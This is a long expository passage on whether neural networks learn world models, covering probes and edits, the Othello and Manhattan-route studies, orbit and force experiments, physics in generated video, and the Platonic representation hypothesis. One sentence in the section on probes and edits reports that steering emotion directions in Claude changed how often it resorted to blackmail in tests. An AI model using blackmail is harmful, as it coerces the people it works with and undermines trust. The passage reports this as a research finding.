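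Shai and colleagues found that transformers keep track of belief states. They first used a process with three hidden states and three symbols, whose belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear function of the trained network's 64 final activations reproduced that fractal. As a check, they paired the activations with the wrong belief states and refitted the function, and the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

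Another process prints two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2$ of 0.95) but not those between next-bit predictions (0.31). No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers had to combine all the layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, show the same geometry.

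Identifiability limits this result because, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same stream of symbols. They expect a network to represent the states of the smallest such process. The network's belief state then summarizes what the data so far imply about future data, and it matches the real hidden states only if the data determine them.

Their processes also had at most five hidden states and three symbols. Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to real language in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions, each of which slightly changed its choice of words. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a second, smaller model on the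 text alone and probed it for the hidden direction.

The probe identified the direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the text was made. A comparison model, trained on text that jumped between the same eight directions without regard to the ring, scored 52%. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the current direction by its words, and a smaller part from learning which direction tends to follow which. The arrangement of the eight directions inside the model is clearer evidence for the ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted the model's activations best, whereas in the comparison model its fit was about average. The ring was fairly faint, though, accounting for 38% of the variation between the eight average activations.

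Networks can also be accurate without representing equivalent situations in the same way. Two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination are equivalent for the rest of the trip. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to find routes through random graphs of 100 points. The networks were about 97% accurate, but their activations for pairs of routes with the same goal and next point had an average similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means identical directions. The figure for unrelated pairs was 0.01.

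Training the networks to predict four steps ahead raised the similarity to 0.44, but training to predict several steps ahead can also strengthen links that don't exist. In a small example where the training data contained only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, training to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a nonexistent link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. Low similarity suggests that these networks keep much of the route history along with the current situation. It doesn't rule out a belief state, because a probe can ignore whatever else the activations contain.

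### What probes and edits can prove

A successful probe proves that a simple function can read a fact from the network's activations. It doesn't prove that the network uses the fact or that it worked the fact out, since the fact may have been in the input. A failed probe proves even less, because the network may encode the fact in a form the probe wasn't trained to read. The first linear probes of the Othello network were trained to predict whether each piece was black or white, but the network linearly encoded whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent.

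Recent studies of emotion show how hard it is to interpret a successful probe. In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, that predict which emotion a character feels in a story that never names it. Barenholtz ran a version of the test on similar stories using static word vectors, which identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. A story about grief can leave out the word "grief" and still mention funerals and tears. The probe results alone therefore can't show that a model represents grief as anything more than a set of related words.

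Edits are stronger evidence because they test whether the network uses what the probe found. Changing the emotion directions in Claude also changed its behavior, including how often it resorted to blackmail in tests, and a comparison with word vectors can't explain that away. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When this model writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words become active before it starts the second line. When researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the model wrote a different second line. The model therefore represents a word before writing it, and that representation affects the words leading up to it.

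The same textbook describes a 2024 study in which Wentao Zhu and colleagues gave two language models stories about a character with a false belief. Probes could separately decode what the character believed and what was true in the story, and editing the models' activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' answers. A later study of several model families found that the representations of characters' beliefs shifted with changes in wording that should have made no difference.

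An edit is more convincing when its effects are specific. If flipping one disc changes the model's moves to exactly those that are legal on the new board, that is hard to explain without an inner board. But when adding a grief direction makes the text sadder, the edit may simply have made sad words more likely. If an edit has no effect, the network may still use the fact, because later layers can restore it from information that the edit left alone. Li, Hopkins and colleagues saw this in Othello, where a flipped disc sometimes reverted in the next layer, and they had to repeat the edit in several layers to make it last.

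A successful edit also doesn't prove that the network always relies on its world model. Nanda and colleagues checked whether the Othello model's inner board became correct at an earlier layer than its predicted moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct before the board was, and this became more common towards the end. Edits to the board still changed the moves in these endgames, so the model seems to combine the board with shortcuts. When few squares are empty, for example, most of them are legal moves, and a rule about the surrounding squares may be enough to predict them.

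van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense of "world model", in which a probe can read the state of the world from the activations, from a strong sense. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, the network must use it, and it must work in new situations. They conclude that the evidence for large language models mostly supports the weak sense. The rhyme and emotion edits show that models use some of what they represent, but each concerns one narrow aspect of the text. Coherence is harder to establish, because it depends on how many separate facts fit together, and a network can predict very well with an inner map that doesn't.

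## Why can a network predict well and miss the law behind its data?

The language model that gave directions in Manhattan comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections, wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained one model only on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if street lengths varied a little, and a third on random walks through the city.

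The models did very well on the usual tests. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route on 97% of trips it had never seen. The models' top-ranked turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

But counting legal moves is a weak test. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards can also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their differences affect which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations of pairs of routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection and share a destination, their possible continuations should be the same. The shortest-route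 model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the random-walk model scored 0.50.

The researchers also reconstructed the map that the random-walk model's directions implied, keeping the intersections in their real places. It had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when they added errors to accurate directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

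Finally, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns, chosen at random. Popular accounts inaccurately describe this as closing streets. The table gives the share of trips that still reached the destination by a valid route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
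| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The random-walk model had an impossible map but handled detours well, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. The models' training data seems to matter more. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so a model trained on shortest routes has no examples of recovering from one. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly. These were small models from 2024, trained only on directions or moves, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

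### From orbits to forces

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicts where a planet will be but doesn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between any two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Newton's law of gravitation covers tides and falling apples as well as orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law.

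A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions of planets from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Its predictions on new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that the planets stood still.

They then trained the same network further to output the force on a planet. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points and had the network fill in the rest, which it did badly. They repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched the network's answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, including

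$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

Three of the five formulas didn't include the distance at all. As a check, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from that method's answers every time. The formulas therefore show that the network's answers didn't follow Newton's law, but they shouldn't be taken as laws the network had learned, because the search returns a formula even when the answers follow no law.

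Missing information doesn't explain the failure. A planet's mass does cancel out of its own motion, since $m\,a=GMm/r^2$ gives $a=GM/r^2$, where $M$ is the sun's mass. A light planet and a heavy one can therefore follow the same orbit, although the force on the heavy one is greater. But the tests allowed for this. For our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1. In the larger test, they supplied two correct forces from every test system. Once one force is known, the others depend only on distance, and the force is four times as strong at half the distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses, and the search still returned a wrong law, $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$.

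### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test called an inductive bias probe. When a learner sees a few labelled examples and guesses the rest, its guesses show which situations it treats as alike. A learner that has learned the rules of Othello should treat two games as alike if they lead to the same board.

In the simplest version, the researchers assign each state of the world a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network on 100 labelled examples, record its predictions for other inputs, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. Accuracy is not the goal, because the examples leave the labels of other states open. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the state that input $x$ leads to, and $\hat m(x)$ the network's prediction after it has seen the examples. The two measures are

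$$\text{same state, same answer:}\quad P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\,\big|\,\varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{different state, different answer:}\quad 1-P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\,\big|\,\varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')\big)$$

Both scores are necessary, since a network that always answers 0 would score perfectly on "same state, same answer". The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

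They tried this on Othello and on a much simpler "lattice" world, in which a walker on a row of five squares steps left, steps right or stays put. All the pretrained networks nearly always predicted legal moves.

| Network | Lattice: same / different | Othello: same / different |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
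| LSTM (an older recurrent design), pretrained | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |

Pretraining helped the transformer recognise when two walks on the lattice end on the same square, but also made it more likely to give different Othello boards the same answer. This is probably because the networks grouped states by which moves were legal. The three middle squares of the lattice all allow the same moves, and only the two ends differ. In Othello, the transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. Another network, trained to output the whole board, often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

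These results need not conflict with other researchers' finding that Othello networks encode the board, because a network can encode the whole board and still generalise from a few examples using the legal moves. The scores may also make the networks look worse than they are. The labels are random, so two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, but even a learner with a perfect inner board might reasonably give similar boards similar labels. Pretraining clearly helped on more natural questions. The pretrained transformer identified which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

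Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models that are now well out of date. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. Textbooks state Newton's law repeatedly, so the models had presumably learned it but didn't recognise that it applied.

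### How a change of encoding produced ellipses and then forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the orbit network had failed because of how its designers had set it up. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Every token starts training with a random vector, so neighbouring intervals are at first no more related than distant ones, and the network has to learn from examples which intervals are close together.

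It had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues probed the token vectors of the original network for the coordinates, they got an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network would struggle to compute distances, and so forces. It still predicted orbits very well, so it presumably had the positions in some less convenient form. In smaller experiments on simple waves, the error of the learned map grew with the number of intervals $V$ and shrank with the amount of data $D$:

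$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

By this formula, ten times as many intervals require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

The coordinates can instead be fed in as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than using tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They fixed it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size they tested.

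This network still did not work from forces, as Newton would have. When it could see up to 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). The network had apparently fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, as Kepler would have done.

Newton's law needs far less history. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, it gives the next position approximately as

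$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. Liu and colleagues therefore limited the network to the two most recent positions. The probes then recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, while the $R^2$ for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse well, so the network had to compute something like the force.

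### Does the repair build in the answer?

Learning from orbits did not inherently cause the failure, since networks trained on similar data learned either ellipses or forces, depending on their design. Some data, though, do fit more than one law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of two laws that agree at the radius where someone observed a motion but differ everywhere else. If a planet circles the sun at a constant distance of 1, forces of $1/r^2$ and $1/r^3$ produce exactly the same orbit. At a distance of 2, the first force would be twice the second. But both orbit experiments used ellipses of many shapes and sizes, which rule out the $1/r^3$ law.

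The repair does build in part of the answer. Treating nearby numbers as nearby places is a mild assumption that suits almost any physical system. Limiting the network to two positions builds in a much more specific assumption, that the next position depends only on the current position and velocity. The network still had to learn from the data that gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

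Limiting the network to two positions also worked partly because the new simulations gave every sun the same mass, whereas the original simulations varied it tenfold. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not how fast that velocity is changing, so a network would need at least a third to tell a heavy sun from a light one. The evidence for forces also comes only from probes, so the network might still fail the inductive bias probe or ignore the force on a new task.

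A bigger problem is that the network that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that computed forces, because a long history averages out noise. A developer choosing between them by prediction error would have picked the one that fitted ellipses. Liu and colleagues could recognise that the other was closer to the underlying law only because they already knew Newton's law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa explains that good results where we know the underlying reality would justify more faith in a model's predictions where we don't. But for an unknown law, nobody would know whether to limit the network to two positions, ten or a thousand.

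Telling the two networks apart requires tests on which they disagree. If a comet passes close to Jupiter, its old ellipse no longer predicts its path, but the law of force still does once Jupiter's pull is included. Good predictions in such cases are evidence that a network has learned the law, in a way that good predictions of ordinary orbits are not.

Later work has mostly added structure too. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) kept next-token prediction but built in the geometry of each pair of bodies, which improved the forecasts. This suggests that the training objective alone isn't the obstacle. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) built in general rules for energy and friction and let the network learn the specific forces. Its model predicted the effects of changed physical parameters where equally flexible networks failed. But the paper acknowledges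 that the user has to supply these rules, so the method doesn't discover laws without supervision.

### Physics in generated video

Video models offer a test on a much larger scale, since they learn from recordings of falling, pouring and colliding objects. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight video models the first frame of each of 40 simple experiments, then measured quantities in the generated videos that don't depend on the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45° with speed $v$ rises to $v^2/4g$ and lands $v^2/g$ away, so its maximum height should be a quarter of its range whatever its speed.

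The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100 and the worst 18.8. All eight models scored at least 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels. They averaged only 26.6 on free fall, where distance should grow with the square of time, even though every video passed a check for visual consistency worth up to 15 points. Animations that obeyed the laws averaged 97.5 on the physical measurements, so faulty measurement doesn't seem to explain the low scores. A model can apparently learn how settled water looks more easily than how fast a ball should be moving at each moment.

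Other tests from 2026 show a similar gap between appearance and physics. In *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 for following a written prompt but 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws, where the five other models scored between 18.7 and 25.3. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) scored Sora 2 and Veo 3 at 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects, but 0.69 and 0.68 for physics. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on physically demanding scenes. People found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training rewards realistic appearance over physical accuracy, and that internet video has too many cinematic edits and too few clear physical interactions.

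Low scores can also have causes unrelated to physics. Physics-IQ, an older test, compares generated videos with recordings of 66 real experiments. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of the test's prompts were unclear. Better prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the model stopped moving the camera. With both the prompts and the recordings corrected, six models scored between about 25 and 35. A score of 100 means that a video matches the real recording as closely as a second take of the same experiment does. A video that shows a different but physically possible outcome still loses points.

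*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) adds that a model could produce a wrong video even if it has learned the law. For example, it might have learned how gravity accelerates a ball but misjudge when the hand lets go. A correct video can also mislead, since a model could reproduce an ordinary fall from thousands of similar clips without having learned anything that would apply on the Moon.

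## Do networks trained on different data converge on one picture of reality?

Good predictions from a single network are weak evidence that it has learned how the world works, and comparing networks might give better evidence. If a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text arranged things in the same way, neither could have copied the other, and the world behind both kinds of data would be an obvious explanation for the similarity.

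In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", and that stronger networks are more alike. They treat images and texts as projections of one world, like the shadows in Plato's cave. They give three reasons for the convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

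Strong networks could resemble each other without representing the world accurately. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that networks trained on the same data may pick up the same quirks, so similarity between image and text networks is stronger evidence that they converge on reality. Phillip Isola, senior author on the convergence hypothesis, told the magazine that half the research community found it obvious and the other half found it obviously wrong.

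### An argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof about contrastive learning. In this kind of training, a network sees two observations and has to tell whether they come from nearby moments or from two moments picked at random. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that observations $a$ and $b$ occur close together, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ their separate probabilities. The network gives each observation a vector $f$ and bases its answer on the product of the two vectors. With unlimited data and perfect training,

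$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant}$$

provided that the world is smooth enough for such vectors to exist. The logarithm is the same quantity that puts the months on a circle in simple word vectors.

Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and so do the two sentences describing those events. The image network and the text network therefore arrive at the same products, even though neither is trained on the other's data.

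The proof thus assumes that observations lose no information, but ordinary text does lose information. Suppose heavy snow, light snow and snowploughs are each present 10% of the time. Ploughs coincide with heavy snow 5% of the time and with light snow 1% of the time. In base 2, the logarithm is 2.3 for ploughs and heavy snow, and 0 for ploughs and light snow. If writers call both kinds "snow", a text network has a single value of 1.6, so it can't match the image network, however well both are trained.

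Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that similarity may rise only to a limit set by the information that the two kinds of data share. They found that longer captions made text networks more similar to image networks. In their most successful example, counting which colours occur together in images and training on which words occur together in text gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also matched human perception.

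### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare two networks by measuring their representational similarity, meaning how similarly the networks arrange the same items. They can't compare the networks' vectors directly, because the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions and use unrelated axes. The literature often calls representational similarity "alignment", a separate idea from aligning AI with human values.

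Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. They gave pictures to one network and the matching captions to the other, and listed each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in both. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two lists for item $i$, the score for $n$ items is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here is an invented example with five items and $k=2$:

| Item | Two nearest pictures | Two nearest captions | Shared |
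|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy street | sunny street, snowy hill | snowy hill, snowman | 1 of 2 |
| Sunny street | snowy street, beach | snowy street, beach | 2 of 2 |
| Snowy hill | snowy street, snowman | snowy street, snowman | 2 of 2 |
| Snowman | snowy hill, snowy street | snowy hill, snowy street | 2 of 2 |
| Beach | sunny street, snowy hill | sunny street, snowman | 1 of 2 |

The networks share eight neighbours out of ten, so the score is 0.8. But random lists would score 0.5 on average, because each item's two neighbours are chosen from only four other items. In general, the score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours listed for each item and $n$ is the number of items.

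With 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and $k=10$, the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as language models got stronger, but only to 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the remaining gap from a perfect score of 1 was noise or real disagreement.

### Why large networks look alike by chance

Other measures compare the whole arrangement. A common one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), starts with a table for each network that lists how similar its vectors are for every pair of items. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables after subtracting their averages, then

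$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that measures like this rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common.

One cause of inflated CKA scores is width, the number of entries in each vector. If both networks produced pure noise with $d$ entries per vector, CKA on $n$ items would be about $d/(n+d)$. For 1,024 items, that is 0.11 with 128 entries and 0.8 with 4,096. The entries of real vectors are correlated, so the inflation is presumably smaller, but it still raises scores more for wider networks. The chance score for shared neighbours doesn't depend on width.

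The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and deeper networks give more. With more comparisons, the best match is more likely to be high by chance. Ten coin tosses give five heads on average, but the best of 144 sets of ten tosses will usually have at least nine.

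To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items many times so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. For each shuffle, they repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. If $s$ is the raw score and $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.5 with $\tau=0.4$ becomes 0.17.

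Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and other measures of overall geometry also lost most of their trend. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are near each other, but not on the distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the original hypothesis, because two networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

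### What happens with 15 million pictures

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that two networks can then pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. Given a picture of a car, both will choose the only other car in the collection. With a million pictures, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

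They therefore looked for neighbours in ever larger collections. At $k=10$, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, which would produce less than one match in a million. The measure itself doesn't cause the drop, because two identical networks would score 1 in a collection of any size, and pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

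The score stayed level as the collection grew when the list of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. In the largest collection, that list contains the nearest 150,000 pictures, and two networks could share many of them just by grouping cars with cars. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that Gröger's "local" agreement concerns broad categories too.

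They also tested whether language models still became more similar to vision models as they got stronger, using 55 models and the original 1,024 pictures. For recent models, similarity levelled off as scores rose on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, but the trend partly continued on two tests closer to predicting ordinary text.

Wikipedia captions may be part of the problem, since many describe little of what the picture shows. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, used detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. Across 21 language models, similarity to a vision model correlated with general knowledge at 0.66 using these captions, compared with 0.46 using the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so content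 apparently mattered more than length. Similarity did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability. Similarity scores between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

These results restore support for the trend, at least for knowledge that pictures and text might share. They don't resolve the objection about broad categories, because Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs. When Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, similarity stopped rising at 100 to 250 words and stayed well below the similarity between two vision models.

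However, their own results suggest that "broad categories" is slightly too strong. When they compared how networks ranked the distances between pictures within a single category, such as one breed of dog, vision and language models matched 77–85% as well as two vision models did. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) also found that similarity collapsed when they removed an object from a picture or scrambled the words of a caption, but not when they changed only appearance. Vision and language models seem to share some detail, though much less than two models of the same kind.

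### Links without lengths

The shared-neighbours measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences. Its global measure without distances uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

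All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance on this measure, and the scores generally rose with capability. You et al. then gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 39%, the average score fell to 35% of its original value for trees and 39% for neighbours. At a stricter setting, both fell below 6%. Stricter settings also weakened the trend with capability.

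They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are. The evidence on distances is convincing. The evidence for global convergence is less so, because an item's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree. Two networks with the same nearest neighbours must therefore share many of the tree's links, which helps explain why the two scores had a correlation of 0.97.

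In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern. They suppose that networks represent an item by adding up directions for its attributes, such as "furry" and "barks". Items that share many attributes will be close together in any good network. But one network may give more weight to fur and another to barking, so the distances between items differ across networks. They also found that pairs of text models were more similar for common words than for rare ones, as one would expect if too few examples make a word's vector noisy.

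### Translating between networks

If two networks arranged items in exactly the same way, it should be possible to match their vectors without knowing which ones represented the same item, much as one could line up two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) tried this with text encoders, networks that turn a passage into a single vector, called an embedding. Its program, vec2vec, learned to translate one encoder's vectors into another's using a separate set from each, with no information about which vectors came from the same text.

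For one pair of encoders, 99% of the translated vectors were closest to the right text's vector among 8,192 candidates. The figure was 0% without translation, and also 0% with a standard method for matching two clouds of points. The translation was only approximate, since the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction.

This is impressive evidence that text encoders have similar geometry. But the test compared only text encoders, and its passages came from the same collection as the training passages. Koepke and colleagues note that similar unpaired matching between images and text has worked on sets of about 100 categories, but argue that it doesn't extend to realistic collections.

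Given some matched pairs of words and image categories, a simple map can carry information from a language model to an image classifier. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found the direction in a language model's activations that most promotes each word. They did the same for each category in image classifiers that had never trained on text. They fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions using about 585 category names and tested it on 120 others. Adding a word's rotated direction to a classifier's activations multiplied the odds of the matching category, relative to the rest, by about 20.

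On a logarithmic scale, this effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own direction. About two thirds of it also applied to closely related categories, so much of the information the rotation transferred was again fairly coarse.

### One world, or one set of human habits?

Photographs and texts come from one world, but people made both. They photograph and write about many of the same things, and divide them into the same categories. Developers then train similar networks on overlapping collections. Each of these facts could make networks alike. (Similarity also can't settle what a representation is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues.)

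Overlap in training data is hard to rule out. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) says that current large models can't have completely independent training data, because most language models draw on the same web archives, books and Wikipedia. Vision models trained only on images share little data directly with language models, but their images often come from the same web, so people's choices about what to post affect both.

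In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how much training data and how many labels small networks shared. In one experiment, every network trained on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits. In some pairs, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, while in other pairs both learned to name the same features. Networks that shared more labels developed more similar representations. In other experiments, sharing more training examples also increased similarity, and sharing both examples and labels had the strongest effect. Shared data and shared categories can therefore each make networks more similar even when the world they represent stays the same.

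Murphy and Brostow's results also suggest that human categories are part of the explanation. Their rotation worked for classifiers trained on human-chosen labels, but vision models trained without labels or captions didn't show the same match, even after the researchers added a simple classifier on top. Yet the activations of such vision models resemble those of language models, and Koepke and colleagues used one of these vision models for most of their tests. Human labels therefore can't be the whole explanation, although people still chose what to photograph.

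Similar architecture seems unlikely to explain most of the match. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the classifiers' trained layers with random ones but kept the architecture the same, the effect of adding a direction fell by a factor of 3.5, so training must have contributed most of the effect.

Everyday categories matter less in scientific models. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an MIT comparison of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive molecules as strings of symbols and others as atomic coordinates, yet they developed similar representations. Few people have everyday words for the surroundings of a carbon atom, so the shared physics is a more plausible explanation here. But a string and a set of coordinates can each specify a molecule almost completely, which is much closer to the lossless case in Huh and colleagues' proof than to a holiday photograph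 and its caption.

An experiment in a simulated world could separate the explanations. One network would learn from rendered images and another from descriptions written by a program. They would have different designs, train on different episodes, and learn categories that divided the objects in unrelated ways. If their arrangements still matched on new episodes, the shared world would be the best explanation. The experimenter could then give the networks the same categories, episodes or design, one at a time, to see how much each adds to the match.

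The crucial test would train two networks with the same labels on worlds where different things occur together. Both networks would learn labels for ploughs, snow and sun, but snowploughs would come out after snow in one world and during heatwaves in the other. If the networks place ploughs differently in their representations, they have learned something about their worlds beyond the labels. If they arrange everything alike, the similarity comes from the labels. The test would need a large collection of episodes, because with only a thousand, the networks might match simply because both group ploughs with other vehicles.

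## Does a model trained on human reports learn the world or what people say about it?

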